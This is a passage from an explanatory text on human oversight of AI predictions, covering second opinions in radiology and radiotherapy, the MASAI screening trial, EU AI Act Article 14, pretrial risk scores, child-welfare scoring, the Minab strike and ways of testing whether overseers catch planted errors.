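The newest model in these trials is ChatGPT-5.1, but most of the evidence comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o or even older image classifiers. A more accurate model leaves less room for a person to improve on it. Suppose a doctor overrides a model's yes-or-no prediction in 10% of cases. If the model is right 80% of the time, the doctor has to catch a quarter of its errors to match the model's accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, the doctor has to catch all of them.

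In a JAMA essay of August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors with AI in five kinds of medical reasoning, including diagnosis and prescribing. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they cite a test in which ChatGPT o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians on a subset of those cases. They still consider collaboration best in radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives little support for collaboration in radiology, since the radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's predictions. Two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

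Nearly all the evidence in the essay comes from written cases and simulations, which favour the AI. A written case gives the AI everything the doctor knows, so the doctor has nothing to add. On a ward, the doctor may have noticed that the patient is confused, or heard from a relative about a drug missing from the records. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history was information the AI lacked, and it improved the readings, whereas the AI's predictions did not.

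## Second opinions and peer review of individual decisions

A doctor who knows something the model doesn't can still misjudge a patient, and a colleague who checks the case may notice the mistake. A peer review of the model applies to every patient the model is used for, but each second opinion takes up a colleague's time, so hospitals have to decide which patients need one and how to organise these checks.

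### Ways to check a decision

Breast cancer screening relies heavily on second opinions. In the UK, two specialists read each scan separately, and the second may or may not know the first one's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. In Norway, a consensus discussion or arbitration usually follows if both readers flag a scan or if they disagree, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Decisions about cancer treatment often go to a *tumour board*, which *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* describes as a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiologists who recommend a treatment together.

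| Arrangement | What it catches | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent double reading | One reader's oversights | A second full reading of every case | Both readers may make the same error |
| Second reader who sees the first opinion | Clear mistakes and gaps in the reasoning | A second reading, often a shorter one | The second reader may anchor on the first opinion |
| Arbitration | Errors that cause a disagreement | A third reading of the disputed cases | It never examines errors on which both readers agree |
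| Case conference | Missing facts and conflicts between specialties | Several specialists' time, plus preparation | A senior member may dominate |
| Later audit of a sample | Repeated faults, including shared ones | A limited number of extra reviews | It comes too late for the patients in the sample |

An audit should use a random sample of decisions, because checking only disputed cases misses errors that reviewers share. If 5% of a unit's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision.

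### Two readers who follow the same model

Suppose two doctors in the surgical unit each miss 10% of the patients who will have a complication. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1% of these patients (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose both doctors see the same model, which also misses 10% of complications. In a share f of cases, each doctor simply follows the model, and in the rest each judges independently. Each doctor still misses 10%, but the chance that both miss a complication becomes

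0.01 + 0.09 × f²

| Share of cases in which each doctor follows the model | Each doctor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The hospital could not detect this change by checking each doctor's error rate, which stays at 10%.

Arbitration does not solve the problem. Suppose each doctor also raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without complications. If the hospital acts whenever either doctor is worried, two independent doctors miss 1% of complications but raise false alarms for 19% of patients without them. If a third independent doctor settles disagreements, both rates are 2.8%, and the third doctor reads 18% of cases. But if the first two doctors each follow the model 80% of the time, they disagree about 6.5% of patients with complications, and the hospital misses 7.4% of complications. A manager might take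 the drop in disagreements as a sign that the doctors had improved.

### Reviewing AI-drawn radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy has real examples of reviewers who share a starting point. Before treatment, staff outline the target and nearby organs on a scan, and software now often draws the first version. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 physicians to correct outlines of bladder targets that software had carried over from an earlier scan. The researchers selected parts of the outline where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm.

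After the physicians corrected the software's outlines, about 70% of the error remained on average. The most effective physician left 43%, and the least effective removed none. A consensus outline calculated from all 13 corrected versions still had about 62% of the error, which was not significantly better than the physicians' average, so adding reviewers did little to remove the errors they had all started from. The researchers chose difficult segments, so errors in a typical outline would be smaller.

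Agreement between reviewers can be misleading. *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared the outlines that two oncologists drew for 15 patients. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between their prostate outlines was 0.78 when they drew by hand and 0.89 when they edited outlines drawn by an AI. But for the prostate and rectum, the edited outlines were generally no closer than the hand-drawn ones to a reference that three experts had agreed on.

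A second reviewer still finds things to change. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) collected data from eight NHS radiotherapy departments, where first reviewers wanted moderate or major edits to 20% of the AI's sets of organ outlines. Some departments had a further review, and those reviewers wanted moderate or major edits to 13% of the 184 sets they scored. The study did not test whether the edits made the outlines more accurate.

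Review also used up the time the AI had saved. Outlining took a median of three days by hand and less than a day with AI, but the review stage grew from one day to three because departments booked review sessions at fixed times. With or without AI, the median time to the end of review was seven days.

*Optimizing peer review rounds in radiation oncology* (Zhang, Bayley and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on peer review of whole treatment plans. Estimates of how often review changes a plan range from 4–7% in a 2013 survey to over 25% in a 2025 meta-analysis. In one study, reviewers caught 55% of the errors planted in plans. A single reviewer took 9.7 minutes of physician time per plan, compared with 20.5 minutes for a team, and gave feedback about as often. For routine plans, one independent reviewer may therefore be a better use of physicians' time than a meeting. Zhang and colleagues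 found no direct evidence that peer review improves tumour control or survival.

*Provider Practices and Perceived Barriers and Facilitators in Improving Quality Practices* reports that review before treatment leads to more recommendations than later review, probably because reviewers look more closely and staff still have time to make changes.

### Second opinions beside a model's advice

A second opinion can also make people reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw an AI model's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews.

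In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another worker's answer as well as the AI's. When that worker usually agreed with the AI, *over-reliance*, or following the AI when it was wrong, fell by 12 percentage points, but *under-reliance*, or rejecting the AI when it was right, rose by 6 points. Both effects were larger when the other worker disagreed with the AI more often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

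The net effect depends on how accurate the AI is. If the two shifts stayed at 12 and 6 points, always showing a second opinion would improve decisions only if the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, always showing one would lower the accuracy of decisions by about 5 points.

But these second opinions were not very accurate. The workers who agreed with the AI most were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants also spent a median of 176 seconds on the whole first experiment, so most can hardly have read 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. The results are better evidence of how people react to conflicting labels than of how a doctor would use a colleague's reasoning.

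In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, those outside the control group could request a second opinion, but only 34% to 39% of them ever did. Across all participants, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant. An exploratory analysis of 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI was more promising. They followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for matched participants who had no such option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. However, people who ask for help may differ from others in ways that the matching missed. They were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%), so letting them choose did little to direct second opinions to the cases where the AI was wrong.

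Professionals may instead give a second opinion too little weight. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's answer and then decided again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the study. When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their original answer 72% of the time, and they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

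### The MASAI breast screening trial

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

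In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening had not detected and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This outcome suits a test of a change in double reading because it includes cancers that every reader missed.

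| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
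| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, meaning they would accept an interval cancer rate up to 1.20 times the rate with standard screening. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole confidence interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard screening.

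The data are compatible with an interval cancer rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI support, so they do not show that it reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline. With a non-inferiority margin of 10%, the trial would have failed. A 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Whether a health service should accept that risk in return for 44% less reading is a value judgement.

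The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening, since the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78% even with 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a real benefit is more likely because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also tested the risk scores and the marks on the scans together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

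### AI as one of the readers

AI can also replace one of the two radiologists. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study that used the company's AI as the second reader. According to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the study used past scans from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, the AI and one human reader were non-inferior to two human readers in sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%.

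Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that an AI paired with a human reader needed a third expert more often than two human readers did. This arbitration offsets some of the time saved by using the AI. But frequent disagreement is not necessarily a fault, since a second reader is useful only if they sometimes disagree with the first.

A more expensive arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results, which protected their independence. Scans with a high AI risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. In the study, this arrangement performed better than conventional reading.

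### A model's advice at a tumour board

Tumour boards can protect their independence by deciding before they see a model's advice. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 patients, partly because the study's ethics committee did not want the models to steer the board. After each decision, the board saw recommendations from two small language models that ran on an ordinary laptop.

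The board changed one of its 17 recommendations, after reading in a model's response that nobody had followed up an unexpected finding on a scan. But board members identified potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. The study was too small to show how often such advice helps, and leading models are far more capable than these two. The one changed recommendation suggests using a model to look for missing information, which takes less of the board's time than debating a complete alternative plan.

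Tumour boards are a scarce resource. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* notes that they need specialised staff, preparation time and structured documentation.

### Where to spend scarce second opinions

A second opinion has value for a patient only if it could change the decision. It is worth requesting when

chance of changing the decision × average loss avoided by the change > cost of the opinion

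In the surgical unit, the threshold for intensive care is 20%, and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a colleague examines patients without seeing the model's prediction. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the colleague is worried about 60% of those who will have a complication and 15% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the following results, with value measured in units of the harm from one false alarm.

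| Predicted risk | Choice without a second opinion | Risk if the colleague is worried | Risk if not | Value of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Ward | 11% | 1% | 0 |
| 14.6% | Ward | 41% | 7% | 0.22 |
| 20% | Either | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| 22.7% | Intensive care | 54% | 12% | 0.29 |
| 60% | Intensive care | 86% | 41% | 0 |

The colleague's opinion can change the decision only if the predicted risk is between about 6% and 35%. The hospital should therefore seek opinions first on the patients closest to the threshold, and stop when another opinion is no longer worth the colleague's time. If some mistakes are much more harmful than others, it should rank patients by the loss it expects an opinion to prevent, not just by their distance from the threshold.

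MASAI gives the highest-risk scans a second reader, which fits this principle because cancer is so rare in screening that most scans are far below the point at which a radiologist would recall the woman. In the surgical unit, the same rule would waste second opinions on patients who clearly need intensive care.

These values assume that the colleague records a judgement before seeing the prediction or the first doctor's decision. An opinion that repeats the model's prediction has no value for any patient.

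This rule will never trigger a second opinion for a high-risk patient whose risk the model wrongly puts at 3%. Doctors should therefore be able to request one whenever they notice something the model leaves out, and the hospital should reserve some reviews for randomly chosen patients. With 20 second opinions a week, for example, it could use 18 for patients near the threshold and two for the random sample, which would reach 60 patients in 30 weeks.

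## Human oversight in high-stakes uses

Second opinions are one form of *human oversight*, the arrangements that let people understand, override or stop a system in use. Courts, child protection agencies and armies also keep a person in charge of a model's output, often because a law or policy requires it. These rules don't always define the person's role clearly.

### Four purposes

An overseer can catch the model's errors, add information it lacks, be accountable for the decision, or hear objections from people the decision affects. A person who does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

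If the surgical unit's medical director approves the model's decisions on overnight care at one a minute, patients know who is responsible, but the director will catch few errors. A nurse who has noticed that a patient is confused adds information, but may not realise that the model used the wrong age. A complaints panel can give an injured patient a fair hearing, but only after the harm.

Accountability depends on the other purposes of oversight. If the director could not have noticed an error, blaming the director for it is unfair and does not protect the next patient. A hospital should therefore decide which purposes each person serves and check each purpose separately.

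### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in policing, hiring and lending. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the official text, which divides the work between the *provider*, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The examples below show what each provision could mean if the surgical unit's model counted as high-risk.

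| Provision | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design and interface let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The screen shows each prediction beside the patient's records |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The hospital plans for doctors who apply the model to the wrong operation |
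| 14(3) | Measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The developer adds an override button, and the hospital provides staff to use it |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Doctors know that the training data included nobody over 80 |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the model is wrong |
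| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Doctors know that 14.6% is the chance of a complication, not its severity |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor can keep a low-risk patient in intensive care |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | The unit can return to its earlier admission rules |
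| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | None, because the model does not identify people |

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match because a wrong one can have serious consequences, according to the rule's recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The second check helps only if the two people make different errors, as with double reading in medicine. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

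Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Awareness of this bias is also a weak safeguard, since flawed advice misled even physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 gives no rights to the people a decision affects, but Article 86 of the same law entitles them to an explanation of some decisions.

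The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by the national standards body Danish Standards, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone systems are those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Remote biometric identification is on that list, so the two-person rule applies from 2 December 2027.

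### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may either release the person on a promise to return to court or demand *cash bail*, a deposit that the person must pay to leave jail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

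*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised field trial of pretrial risk scores, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), only if the case number ended in an even digit. In preliminary data, providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

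*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the score made decisions more accurate in 1,891 of these cases. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then behaved badly. Nobody can observe how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. But because the two groups of cases were comparable, the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between them.

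The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, and the judge's overrides were not reliably correct. However, following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did, so keeping a human in charge prevented some errors.

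*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, release without bail fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of people in cases with the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other cases, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

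Danser and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may have distinguished poorly between high and low risks in Dane County, and bail may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail. If that share also held for the 13% of high-scoring people for whom the decision changed, the extra bail would have prevented misconduct by fewer than 1 in 100 of the high-scoring group, so even an excellent overseer could have achieved little.

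In a second trial, judges were harsher than the same score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. In 53% of all cases without the PSA, the judge demanded bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the PSA, this happened in 46% of cases.

Whether that change is an improvement depends on how much harm one assigns to bail and to new crimes. The more harmful one considers bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what people will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Bail might stop one person from offending and make another with the same score more likely to offend. A judge who overrides the score for that reason has not misjudged the risk, so a high override rate alone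 is not evidence of bad oversight.

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is high enough, the tool also marks the case for mandatory investigation. Workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate these cases.

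For more than a year, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, often because database queries returned zeros in error. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores in live cases would have been unethical, so the fault provided a rare test of whether professionals notice errors.

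The workers noticed some of the wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases, but in 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had recognised real problems.

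But more than half of the families flagged by mistake were still investigated. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the study's main standard was the recalculated score rather than what later happened to the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it. It also cites a study in which the workers received very little information about how the tool worked and made a game of figuring it out. What they knew about the families may therefore have mattered more than their understanding of the tool.

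A randomised trial in another US county measured harm to children more directly. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 cases in which teams of about five workers decided whom to investigate. In a random share of cases, the teams could consult a score for the risk of foster care, and they did so at least 73% of the time. Children in the cases where the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

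The teams shifted their efforts towards children at greater risk of harm, but did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to consider information it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than those of the teams that used it. They relied on a model for this estimate because letting an algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

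The contrast with Dane County suggests that a score is more useful when the people using it have other information and the decision can change the outcome. The trials also differed in many other ways, including the score itself and the use of teams, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting allows far less time for review, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform, the same day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

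Accounts of the death toll differ. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, puts it at 168 civilians. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a newsletter critical of the Trump administration, reports that at least 123 of the dead were children and that President Trump at first blamed Iran.

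The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but it had not published its findings by late November. What is public about the causes comes mostly from leaks:

- **Outdated intelligence.** The site had changed but the military's record of it had not kept up, as Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains.
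- **Staffing and reliance on AI.** The unreleased review reportedly also blames cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The headline names only the AI.
- **The target recommendation.** EconoTimes repeats a report by Bloomberg that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
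- **The final decision.** David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference that he believed a human had made it. This is an opinion, not a finding of the investigation.

Erfan and EconoTimes both cite Bloomberg, and IBTimes UK describes the same unreleased review, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It is not publicly established what part Maven played in choosing the site, who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they had. It is also unknown whether analysts without AI would have caught the error, since they might have used the same outdated record.

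A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Staff can review targets in parallel and may have prepared many in advance, so this is not the time each one received. But a serious new check of every target, at 30 minutes each, would have taken 500 hours of work, or 21 analysts working for the full 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

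Even if a human made the final decision, that person may not have been able to catch the error. Someone who approves a strike based on an outdated record can be accountable for it, but can discover the mistake only by checking newer information.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

The researcher Ben Green considers this problem typical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The policies also make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, because a human will supposedly correct it, and they shift responsibility for its failures from the agency and the developer to the person overseeing it.

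Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions made *solely* by automated means, and gives people the right to contest those it allows. An agency could try to avoid these rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything, but European regulators say such token involvement does not count as human involvement.

People do sometimes catch errors. The workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and Grimon and Mills found that teams with a score protected children better than teams without one. These results show that human oversight can work, but not that legally requiring it is enough. The workers had independent information, experience and real discretion, none of which a rule provides by itself.

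Another reply is that removing the human could be worse. In Dane County, using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. This is a good argument against full automation, but Green could answer that an agency should also consider not using the score at all. The trial found no benefit from showing it to judges.

Defenders of Article 14 can add that the Act treats oversight as a further safeguard, particularly against risks that remain after its other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, have been applied. Having a person involved can also be useful for reasons other than catching errors, for example because a defendant can argue with a judge but not with a score. These points answer the charge that oversight is pointless, but not the charge about blame, because a reviewer with 86 seconds and an old photograph is still easy to punish.

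Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency went ahead. This is a better rule than simply requiring a human to oversee the algorithm, because it places the burden of proof on those who can change the system, the staffing and the deadlines. It also requires a way to measure how well oversight works.

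### Testing whether oversight works

Oversight requires "AI literacy, training and authority", according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The cases above suggest that overseers also need time, independent information and feedback. An organisation can test whether these conditions are met by planting errors, which means deliberately mixing wrong outputs in with correct ones. To avoid harm, it should use closed cases or correct each error before anyone acts on it.

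Catching errors is only half of the test, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch them all. Let e be the share of the model's yes-or-no outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and f the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. The change in accuracy is

e × c − (1 − e) × f

Suppose the surgical unit's model is wrong in 5% of cases, and doctors override 60% of its wrong outputs and 4% of its right ones. Their overrides correct errors in 3% of all cases but introduce errors in 3.8%, so the hospital would make fewer errors if it always followed the model. If doctors overrode only 2% of the right outputs, they would improve on the model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should weight the errors by the harm they do.

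The Allegheny fault worked like an unplanned version of this test. Workers overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that were wrong, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. Some overrides of correct labels may have been justified, since risk is not the only reason to investigate a family.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or reviewers will become unusually suspicious. At an error rate of 5%, a test with 40 errors needs 800 cases. If reviewers catch 24 of the 40, their true detection rate is probably between about 45% and 75%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not a small one.

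| Condition | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Give some reviewers their normal workload and others twice as long per case | Reviewers with more time catch many more errors |
| Information | Plant some errors that only an outside source would reveal, such as an outdated record | Reviewers catch errors visible on the screen but miss these |
| Skill | Compare override rates for planted errors and for correct outputs, separately for new and experienced staff | The two rates are similar |
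| Authority | Run drills in which a reviewer has good reason to override or stop the system, and time the result | Managers reverse the decision, or the system keeps running |
| Feedback | Count how many overrides the reviewer later learns the outcome of, and repeat the test after six months | Reviewers rarely learn the outcome, or do not improve |

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet in court, because a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns how that person would have behaved if released. Closed cases with known outcomes can provide some of the missing feedback.

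Planted errors do not test whether people can contest a decision. To test that, an agency can count how many of the people affected learn that a model contributed to it, how many appeal, and how often a reviewer who was not involved in the original decision changes it. To test accountability, an auditor can draw past decisions at random and check whether the records name someone who had the information and the power to decide differently.
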